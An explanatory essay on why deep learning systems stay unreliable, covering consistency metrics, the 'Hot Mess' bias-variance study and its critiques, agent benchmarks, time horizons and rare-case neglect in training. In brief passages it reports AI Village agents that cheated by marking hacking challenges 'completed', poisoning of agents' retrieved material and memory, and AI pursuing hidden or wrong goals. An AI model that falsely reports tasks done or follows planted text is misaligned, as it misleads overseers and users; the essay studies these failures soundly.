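# Why unreliability in deep learning resists simple fixes

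## What is reliability, and how does it differ from accuracy, security and good intentions?

Reliability is the degree to which a system consistently does its intended job under stated conditions and, when it fails, does so in foreseeable and limited ways. Accuracy is only the share of test cases that a system gets right. Deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), has produced very accurate systems whose remaining failures nobody can foresee or bound. Researchers disagree about whether better engineering will fix this or whether the problem is inherent in the technique.

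### Networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph, pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Its output becomes an input to the next layer. "Deep" refers to the number of layers.

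Nobody writes the weights by hand. Engineers start with random ones and feed in examples whose right answers they know, and a loss function scores how far each output lies from the right answer. An algorithm then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats the step a great many times. In symbols, training looks for weights θ that make

(1/n) × Σ loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

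small, where f_θ is the network, x_i is one of n examples and y_i is its right answer. This is an average, and it contains no term for which examples carry the error.

A language model is a network that learns in this way to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment; software draws one, appends it and runs the network again. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and, in "reasoning" models, to write out many intermediate steps before answering. Because the software draws words at random, the same question can produce different answers. Users can often make it always choose the most probable word instead, but some variation remains. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) attribute this to hardware effects such as rounding, which varies with how busy the server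 is.

An AI agent is a language model with tools attached, such as a web browser or a customer database. The model writes an action, software carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and this repeats until the task ends. *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, from the German research centre DFKI, cites experts who regard unreliability as a bigger problem for agents because people have less control over what an agent does along the way.

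### Four ways to go wrong

Trustworthiness covers the properties that justify relying on a system, including reliability, robustness, transparency, fairness and security. NIST, the US standards institute, defines reliability, following an international standard, as the ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. A lender's model that applied the same unfair rule to every applicant could meet that definition without being trustworthy.

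An AI system may produce a bad result because it lacks the skill. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) asked models that take both images and text to follow a path through a picture and answer with a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on the same image, they gave the identical wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for chance to explain this. The errors were systematic, so asking again would not have helped much.

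The failure may also be one of security, meaning that an attacker defeated the system. An attacker can steer an assistant by planting text in a document it will later retrieve. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments that poisoned both retrieved material and an agent's stored memory. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that a network gets them wrong, are also attacks. Attacks differ from other failures in that the rarity of an input offers no protection, because an attacker can keep sending one that would turn up only once in a billion ordinary uses.

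A third possibility is that the system is competent but pursues the wrong goal, in which case getting better at that goal makes it worse for its users. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes agents in AI Village, a public project, that cheated at a hacking exercise by marking its challenges "completed".

Finally, the system may have the skill and the right goal but apply the skill unreliably. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer-service agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approving it three times and refusing it twice.

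A single incident rarely shows which of the four kinds of failure occurred. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy ruled out, and a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay damages. The chatbot may have lacked knowledge and given that answer every time, or it may have been unreliable and given it only, say, one time in twenty. The customer's transcript would look the same either way, so only repeated runs could distinguish the two.

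The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, also separates unreliability from wrong goals. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report covers reliability and loss of control under separate headings, though it classes both as malfunctions. It finds that no combination of current methods entirely eliminates reliability failures.

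### Four dimensions from aviation and nuclear power

Industries where failures can kill people have long refused to describe a system by its average success. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University surveyed these industries' standards and found four recurring concerns.

Consistency means getting the same result when the same task runs again. Aviation regulators require flight-critical software to be deterministic, since good average performance is of little use to a pilot who cannot predict what the software will do this time. The refund agent above is not consistent in this sense.

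Robustness means maintaining performance when conditions change in ways that should matter little or not at all. Aircraft makers test sensors in extreme temperatures and under vibration. Likewise, an agent should take the same action whether a user writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan".

A system is predictable if users can judge from its stated confidence when it will succeed. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate a probability for each. The Princeton group imagines a coding agent that issues warnings with 90% confidence but is right only 55% of the time. A team that blocked software changes because of those warnings would hold up a lot of good work.

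The remaining dimension is safety, which the group defines narrowly as limited severity of failure. Aviation certification aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but allows minor failures far more often. Similarly, two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks are equally accurate, but if one misnames folders when it fails and the other permanently deletes documents, the second is less safe.

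The group does not cover attacks or the alignment of an AI's values. It warns that an agent could score well on consistency, robustness and calibration (agreement between stated confidence and actual success) while pursuing goals its user does not share, so good intentions are a separate requirement. The four dimensions are also a working measure and fall short of the full engineering concept of reliability. Pan and colleagues insist that, under that concept, a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence.

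### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents face the same large set of tasks. Agent A always solves the same 90% of them and always fails the rest. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.9. A test that runs each task once gives both a score of about 90%.

Two measures with confusingly similar names tell them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where an automatic test can pick out the good attempt and discard the others. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, proposed it for jobs where each customer gets one attempt, and newer tests such as *T1-Bench* (2026) report both. To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and works out what share of all possible groups of k runs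 contains successes only:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For pass@k the tester works out the share of groups that contain failures only, C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averages it over tasks and subtracts the result from 1.

Agent A passes all eight runs on 90% of the tasks and never does on the other 10%, so its pass^8 is 0.90. Agent B has a 90% chance of passing each run of any task, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43.

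| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one run | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | above 0.9999999 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

Pass@8 even puts B ahead, since B is almost certain to succeed at least once on anything.

A user can plan around A's failures by trying each kind of task once, giving the ones A cannot do to a person, and letting A do the rest unchecked. This doesn't work for B, which is as likely to fail on a task it has just completed correctly as on any other. The user must therefore check every result or accept that one in ten is wrong without knowing which.

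This advantage depends on the user recognising A's bad tasks beforehand, which can be hard even when the pattern of failure is fixed. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) took school arithmetic problems and varied the names and numbers in them, producing about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of one small OpenAI model's failures occurred in versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one of these, the model had to calculate two sevenths of 84, which is 24, but it answered 12. No user would have guessed this pattern, even though the failure repeats consistently. Agent A is consistent by construction, but whether it is predictable depends on what its bad tasks look like.

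Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts and had a pass^8 of about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 61% if it had failed like A, and about 2% if it had failed like B.

A system that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so the distinction between reliability and accuracy disappears at perfect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but reply that models are far from perfect on realistic agent tasks and that testers keep writing harder ones. Kim and colleagues found that models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy still differed in failure rate by up to 2.4 times, for example 0.025% against 0.061% on one problem. They present this as evidence that reliability is a separate axis of quality. However, a failure rate is accuracy measured to more decimal places, and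 it does not show whether the failures resemble A's or B's, although the difference matters to anyone who runs a system millions of times.

### Systematic and random error

Engineers had divided errors in a similar way well before language models. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to building language-processing software, describes systematic errors as sharing a cause, such as a term missing from the program's dictionary, so one repair removes many failures. Random errors, such as those from novel misspellings, have no shared cause, and patching them one by one tends to do damage elsewhere.

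Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship programme of the AI company Anthropic, turned the division into a measurement and tied it to a question about safety. If a very capable AI does something its makers did not intend, will it be steadily pursuing a wrong goal, or will it be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all? They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, variance is the scatter of single answers around that average, and

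error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, where every error repeats exactly, to 1, where the errors are pure scatter. (Randomness here means variation between runs of the same input, so a rare misspelling that a system gets wrong every time counts as random in the guide's sense and as systematic in this one.)

If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the error is the squared distance from 1, both agents have an average error of 0.10. All of A's error is bias, because A fails in the same way each time on the tasks it gets wrong. B averages 0.9 on each task, so its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09. The error-incoherence is therefore 0 for A and 0.9 for B.

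The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models current in summer 2025, on multiple-choice questions, software repair and questions about an AI's attitudes to safety. The most consistent result was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning varied markedly more, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

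Results for model size were more mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more systematic than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed level or rose with size, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. They also ran a toy experiment, training small networks to imitate, step by step, an algorithm that minimises a simple function. Increasing the size of these networks reduced bias much faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that networks learn the objective before they learn to pursue it steadily, and conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the plant melt down.

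*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, criticizes the paper. Its most relevant objection here is that bias can come from a missing skill as well as from a wrong goal. A system that cannot do a task fails at it consistently, and consistent failure counts as bias whatever the system was aiming at. Agent A, for example, has an error-incoherence of 0 but need not have a wrong goal. The small networks in the toy experiment were likewise too weak to follow the algorithm, so the fall in bias with size reflects growing skill and is not evidence about intentions. The objection seems correct, because the measure only separates errors that repeat from errors that do not.

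RobertM also points out that a ratio doesn't show how large the errors are. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million is almost entirely "incoherent" but hardly ever wrong, so its incoherence is a poor reason to call it incapable of pursuing a goal. In the comments under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors replied that this would still be better, because any unintended goal would then vary from run to run. The same author argued that an AI's hidden aims would show up as bias, but that is true only if the test brings them out.

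RobertM, the critic, finds that in most experiments larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. By the author's count, incoherence rose with capability in two of three settings, but one was the toy experiment and the other was a survey in which people ranked AIs, animals and organisations by intelligence and coherence. The evidence for actual language models is mixed, and the group now describes the relationship as inconsistent in its revised summary. The group also conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what one of them would more precisely call "cross-sample error-consistency".

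The result on length has held up better. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but disputes its cause. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one can, in which case the correlation would come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the scatter itself has several causes. An agent may lose track of information it read much earlier, act without looking up something it could have checked, or have a real gap in its values. The post proposes telling these apart by repeating the lost information just before the decision, then offering the agent a chance to ask for more, and seeing which failures remain. Its author expects lost information to account for most of them, especially in long tasks. No experiment has backed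 this prediction so far, but if it is right, much apparently random error has a cause that engineers could address.

In other measurements, errors are mostly systematic. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models two versions of the same mortgage-processing problems and found that a model that got one version wrong was 3 to 10.7 times more likely to get the other wrong, depending on the model. It concludes that most errors come from false beliefs rather than chance, but the ratio does not show this, because questions differ in difficulty. A model that guessed on the hardest tenth of the questions, wrong half the time, and slipped at random on one in a hundred of the others would have a ratio of nearly 12 without any false beliefs. The identical wrong colour sequences in the path-following test are better evidence, because random slips would not keep producing the same answer.

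The arithmetic failures that Kim and colleagues found repeat in the same way, but the group counted an answer as a failure only after taking a majority vote over many runs, which removes most random errors. These findings need not contradict the hot-mess paper. School arithmetic takes a few steps, and errors in Hägele and colleagues' data are most systematic when reasoning is short. An agent working through a long task is more prone to random errors, and it often cannot undo an action and try again.

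## Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

Between early 2024 and mid-2026, new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved a steadily growing share of standard test tasks. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measured the reliability of 15 of these models and found that it improved much less. In two benchmarks from November 2026 that tested whether models can repeat their successes, even the best models often could not. It is less certain that reliability has stood still, because some of Rabanser and colleagues' measures depend on accuracy in ways that can hide progress.

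### Fifteen models on two tests

The Princeton group gave every model two sets of tasks. The first was 165 of the questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People usually answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly. The second set came from τ-bench, the customer-service test. Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

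Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. To test robustness, the group had another language model rewrite the instructions in five ways that kept their meaning but imitated real users' typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In further runs, software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls with probability 0.2, or changed field names and date formats. Each agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing, and a language model searched the transcripts for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

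The group's measure of whether an agent repeats its results is outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs in which the agent solved task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0 if the agent succeeds half of the time. Agent B from the previous section, with p = 0.9 on every task, scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, while Agent A scores 1. Five runs give only a rough estimate of p, and this pushes the scores up. B would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeded at random half of the time would score 0.2 instead of 0.

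The group averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into a single reliability score. It left out safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months, the combined score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The group suspects that consistent behaviour is easier in τ-bench's closed environment, which has a fixed set of tools, than on the open web.

Some dimensions of reliability improved much more than others. Calibration got noticeably better, most of all in Claude models. Recent models also violated fewer constraints, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or declined on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in all models. From run to run, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in a different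 order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

The combined score treats all of this variation as unreliability. Outcome consistency makes up only a third of the consistency score, and so a ninth of the total. Another third depends on whether the agent took the same path each time, and the last third on whether it used the same resources. An auditor may well want the same path every time, but a customer who gets the right refund has no reason to mind whether the agent looked up the order before or after the policy. The group concedes that varied paths can be an advantage and suggests leaving out path consistency where flexibility matters.

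Most models coped well with faults and changed formats in the robustness tests, but rewritten instructions clearly hurt several of them, mainly on GAIA. The group finds it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than a change of wording. The fault test may have been easy, though. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around a tool makes up to three attempts to recover from a fault before the agent sees anything, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Only 10.5% of faults survive all three attempts, affecting about one tool call in fifty. If the experiment ran this way, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well agents deal with failing tools.

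Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs diverge more. They did not test this, and there are two simpler explanations. First, a weak model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it. The group gives this as the likely reason some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones. Second, the settings differed. The group switched off random word choice where it could, but reasoning models do not offer that option and ran with their defaults. The paper lists six of its 15 models as reasoning models, none of them small.

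### How accuracy affects the consistency score

Outcome consistency is not independent of raw accuracy, although the Princeton group describes its metrics that way. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)², which is its value when the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task.

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible consistency |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 |
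| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 97% | 0.88 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

Consistency rises automatically as accuracy nears 100%. In the middle of the range, the consistency formula can hide an improvement. If one model solves each task 20% of the time and its successor solves each task 80% of the time, both score 0.36, although the successor is far more useful. We would expect consistency to stay flat if models' accuracy climbed through the middle of the range while their errors stayed equally random.

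The small number of tasks adds noise. The τ-bench set has 26 tasks, so passing or failing one more changes accuracy by almost four percentage points. The two benchmarks also give different results for the same agent, and Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton group's own summary, warns that reliability scores from a single benchmark can mislead. Even two benchmarks are weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry.

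### Everyday tasks

We can avoid part of this problem by taking only the tasks that an agent can do at all and asking how often it succeeds every time. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that let us work this out for more recent models. Its 100 tasks are built around the most common kinds of request among more than 10 million that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. In one task, the agent must pick a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. The saved listing for one restaurant shows it as open, but an email confirms that a private party has booked it for the evening.

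The group tested 12 models in five harnesses, the programs that let a model read files and take actions. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. With one model missing from one harness, this came to 53,100 runs. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures above them.

| | Average over all models and harnesses | GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer |
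|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 44.4% | 62.5% |
| At least one success in three | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Three successes in three | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Mixed results | 33.0% | 26.3% |
| Three successes, if at least one | 46% | 65% |

GPT-6 Astra would succeed three times out of three on 62.5% of the tasks if it always failed on the same ones, like Agent A, and on about 24% if it failed like Agent B. It actually did so on 48.8%, which is closer to A, so most of its failures repeat. Its results were mixed on about a quarter of the tasks, though, and on those a single test would have misled its user about what to expect.

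GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than average and also more dependable. Of the tasks it solved at least once, it solved 65% all three times, compared with an average of 46%. Some of this advantage again follows from accuracy alone, since an agent that rarely fails is likely to succeed on all three attempts. The comparison covers models at a single point in time, so it cannot show a trend, but it is evidence against the idea that consistency does not improve with capability.

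An attempt passes this test only if it meets every criterion. The agent chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts at the restaurant task, but only 152 passed. Of the rest, 331 failed only because the user had asked for the names of the files supporting the budget and timing, and the answer left out one or both. Such an omission counts as a failure, just as sending the guests to a closed restaurant would.

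Some of the inconsistency also comes from the grader. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and when it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Each run in the main experiment got only one grade, so this inconsistency could explain a good part of the mixed results. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, acknowledges that some of the variation may come from the grader. The grader also seems somewhat too harsh. Human annotators who checked its verdicts on single criteria overturned 16 of 80 fails but only 12 of 198 passes.

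Higher accuracy did not always mean greater safety either. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed a safety criterion, such as keeping private information out of a reply. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked fourth for accuracy but failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's 9.4%. These rates overstate the danger, because an answer can fail some safety criteria merely by leaving something out. One criterion required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and 79.5% of attempts failed it, including any that didn't mention the pickup.

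ShellBench also helps assess a weakness of the Princeton study, which used only one agent design for each of its two tests. The choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in ShellBench's pass rates, and the choice of harness only 0.36%. (The OpenClaw Foundation, which led the work, makes one of the harnesses.) Using a single design therefore probably has little effect on comparisons between weak and strong models, but it could mislead anyone comparing two strong ones. Among the five best models, the harness explained 16.5% of the variation, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its own average in one harness. These results cover only pass rates, and the effect on consistency could be different.

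### Easy questions

ShellBench tasks are so messy that even a careful person might overlook something. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The Google researchers wrote 544 such prompts, in families of four close variants, and gave them to 18 models.

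The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and each succeeded at least once in every family of variants. On average, they answered every variant correctly in every run for 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4% by model. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families with at least one success and the share with no failures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

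Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that gets 97% of answers right, with its errors scattered at random, will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The perfect at-least-once score means that the best models got at least one variant right in every family, but their errors may still not have been random. A model could answer three variants correctly every time and the fourth wrongly every time. To a user, that would look much like the juggling-ball failures, most of which involved a single fraction.

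Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols, perhaps because it cannot recover a detail the model misread in the image. The exam probably understates how reliable these models are for someone who uses them only for text.

Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd next to the model's other abilities. The same models would therefore do better on easy questions in general than the 85.8% figure suggests. But the filter also admits questions that models rarely get wrong. If each of the five models errs on a question one time in fifty, there is still a one-in-three chance of at least one error in the 20 tries. The exam probably contains a mixture of questions that expose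 real weaknesses and questions that a model happened to miss. The results show that the best models still fail at things almost anyone can do, but not how often an ordinary user will encounter such a failure.

### Long tasks

An agent working on a long task has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability s, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes n steps with probability sⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes 37% of 100-step tasks, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. An error rate too small to notice in a short exchange can therefore make an agent fail most long tasks. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete with a given probability.

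METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by task length, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. It fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the group finds it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

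Few employers would accept a worker who fails half of the time, so the higher thresholds matter more in practice. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate them. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. The success rate then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

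S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where t is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon, which serves as the agent's half-life. Setting S to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 H, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% the result is 0.0145 H, about a seventieth. One rationale for the constant rate, in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the web edition of the essay, is that a task consists of a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt.

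A model with a constant failure rate fitted METR's data on research-engineering tasks well, but other models fit them too. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a measure of its difficulty, much as a chess rating measures an opponent's strength. In the plain version of that model, the chance of success is H/(H + t), where t is the task's length and H is the length at which the chance is 50%. According to the post, this model fits the data about as well as a constant failure rate does, without assuming that a long task is a chain of short ones.

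Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of the METR data that added one parameter, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

With k = 1 this is the original model. With k below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start and declines as the task goes on. The estimates for all the AI models were significantly below 1 and clustered around 0.6. A declining rate makes the high thresholds harder to reach, because more of the failures fall in the early part of a task, where short tasks are exposed to them as well. Applied to a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the three formulas give very different answers:

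| Model of failure | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Difficulty rating | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Declining rate, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |

The data don't yet show which is right. METR's curve is related to the difficulty rating but more flexible, and Ord reports that it fits slightly better than the declining-rate formula while predicting a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord slightly favours the declining rate as more plausible before looking at the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Much useful work needs at least 99% reliability, so the length of task that an agent can safely do unchecked is largely unknown.

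The estimates are more informative about the trend. As models improved, k hardly changed, and nearly all of the progress came from a lower failure rate at every stage of a task. If that is right, the 80% and 99% horizons have grown in proportion to the 50% horizon. In this sense reliability has kept pace with accuracy, although the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons is as large as ever. Reliability on a task of fixed length has improved greatly. As the 50% horizon grows from one hour to 27, the chance of failing a one-hour task falls from 50% to 2.5% if the failure rate is constant, and to about 9% if k is 0.6. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so these figures are only a rough guide. Individual models can also depart from the pattern, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with an excellent 50% horizon but only an average one at 80%, which puzzled Ord.

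Failure rates also don't always decline over the course of a task or conversation. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became more erratic as conversations went on, inventing facts and turning hostile, until Microsoft limited their length. METR's tasks have a definite end and a checkable result, and an agent that has got past the early obstacles may have the hardest part behind it. An open-ended conversation doesn't get easier in this way.

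We also can't tell Agent A from Agent B using METR's success rates or time horizons alone. Failures caused by a chain of risky steps would be mostly random, so another attempt might succeed, but an agent would fail again at a task that is simply too difficult. In the hot-mess experiments, random errors made up a larger share of all errors as reasoning got longer, which fits the chain of risky steps better.

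### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

If task horizons keep doubling every few months, models might approach perfect accuracy, and reliability would then need no separate study. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this objection in an appendix and compare it to one about fairness. A perfect classifier would make no more mistakes for one group than for another, but people still measure the fairness of real classifiers, which do make mistakes.

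They reply that the argument is correct at the limit but "practically vacuous", because models remain far from it and researchers keep designing harder tasks. Before models reach that limit, equally accurate ones can still differ as Agents A and B do. Developers can target repairs only at failures that stay within a fixed, identifiable set of tasks.

The appeal to harder benchmarks is the weakest part of this reply. An airline that uses an agent for refunds needs it to be reliable at refunds. If the agent handles 99.99% of them correctly, the same model's failures on a new, harder test don't matter to the airline. So for any fixed job, the objection gets stronger as models improve. Consistency rises automatically as accuracy approaches 100%, which is a real benefit to the user as well as a flaw in the metric.

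How reliable a model must be depends on how often it runs and who checks its output. The five best models in Humanity's First Exam answered 96% to 98% of individual questions correctly, but made at least one error in about one in seven question families. A programmer who reads every suggestion can tolerate such errors, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread despite their mistakes. When a customer-service system acts without review, every error reaches a customer.

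The group's point about robustness is harder to answer, because a benchmark measures accuracy only on particular questions in particular words. A model could answer all of them correctly in every run and still fail when a user rephrases one, as several models in the Princeton study did on GAIA. Reliability would become redundant only if a model were perfect on every input it receives in use, and a perfect score on a fixed test cannot establish that.

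## Why does training for average accuracy leave unreliable behaviour behind?

Training lowers a network's average error, and standard tests also measure average error. Neither limits how badly the network can do on a particular input. Some researchers conclude that unreliability is built into deep learning. To judge that claim, we need to know how training for a good average produces unreliable networks and whether a different way of training could avoid this.

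### The structural claim

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025), in *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints*, write that deep learning has always lacked trustworthiness because its fundamental approach has not changed. They contrast it with expert systems, which reason from rules written by human specialists. Expert systems are easier to trust because people can trace their decisions back to the rules, but they never matched deep learning's abilities in other areas.

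The three researchers make a similar comparison with ordinary software. Ideally, a programmer starts with a method that provably solves the problem, and errors enter only when people turn the method into code. Deep learning extracts a method from examples, so engineers have no correct method to check the network against.

In the preprint of their paper, Boche and colleagues (2024) leave open whether untrustworthy behaviour is "structurally inherent" or whether suitable changes could avoid it. Their proofs cover only what a digital computer can guarantee in certain reconstruction problems, and they warn that the conclusions may not carry over to other tasks. They concede that human intelligence might not meet their standard, and that self-driving cars could prevail without meeting it if they improved accident statistics.

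The historical claim is therefore an observation that doesn't settle the cause. A fault that has lasted this long may be inherent, or people may not have found the remedy yet. How much has stayed the same is also debatable. Boche and colleagues themselves list new network designs, training on unlabelled data and learning from human feedback among the field's advances, but all of these use an algorithm that adjusts weights to lower an average loss.

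*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) had made a related case earlier, setting out ten concerns about the technique and suggesting that it "may well be approaching a wall". Its claims about capability have not held up. Marcus wrote that no deep learning system could draw open-ended inferences with anything like human accuracy, and knew of no attempt to use one for questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Language models now answer such questions routinely. The agents in ShellBench's restaurant task, for example, almost always inferred which venue was really available.

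Two of Marcus's ten concerns were about reliability, and these have lasted better than the others. One was that deep learning gives good approximations that users cannot fully trust. Marcus cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test. The average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Agents have improved greatly since, but several that the Princeton group tested still performed worse just because the instructions were reworded.

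Marcus was also concerned that deep learning is hard to engineer with. He cited the researcher Léon Bottou, who noted that aircraft designers build complex systems from simpler ones whose performance they can guarantee, while machine learning offers no comparable guarantees. A recent example is the drop in GPT-6.1 Sol's ShellBench score in one harness, where its results elsewhere were a poor guide to how it would work as part of that system.

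Marcus thought that deep learning works well when there is enough data and the test set closely resembles the training set, and that, like any statistical method, it does worse when those assumptions fail. He did not think its mathematics was flawed. The mechanisms below can cause problems when the assumptions fail, and some can do so even when they hold.

### Rare cases weigh little

In *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?* (2024), Kutyniok writes the training objective as a plain sum of losses, which gives every example equal weight. A type of case therefore counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data.

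Suppose that one in 10,000 training images shows a rare disease. A common loss for classifiers is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Compare two possible settings of the network's weights:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer, common cases | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| Probability of the right answer, rare cases | 0.7% | 90.5% |
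| Loss on common cases | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Loss on rare cases | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| Average loss | 0.1005 | 0.1010 |

Version 2 is far better for patients with the rare disease and imperceptibly worse for everyone else. But its average loss is higher, so training that lowers the average loss produces a model closer to Version 1.

Like training for average accuracy, a standard test barely separates a model that handles rare cases correctly from one that doesn't. If a rare case occurs on average once in 10,000 images, a random test set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none. If the set contains one, a mistake on it lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points.

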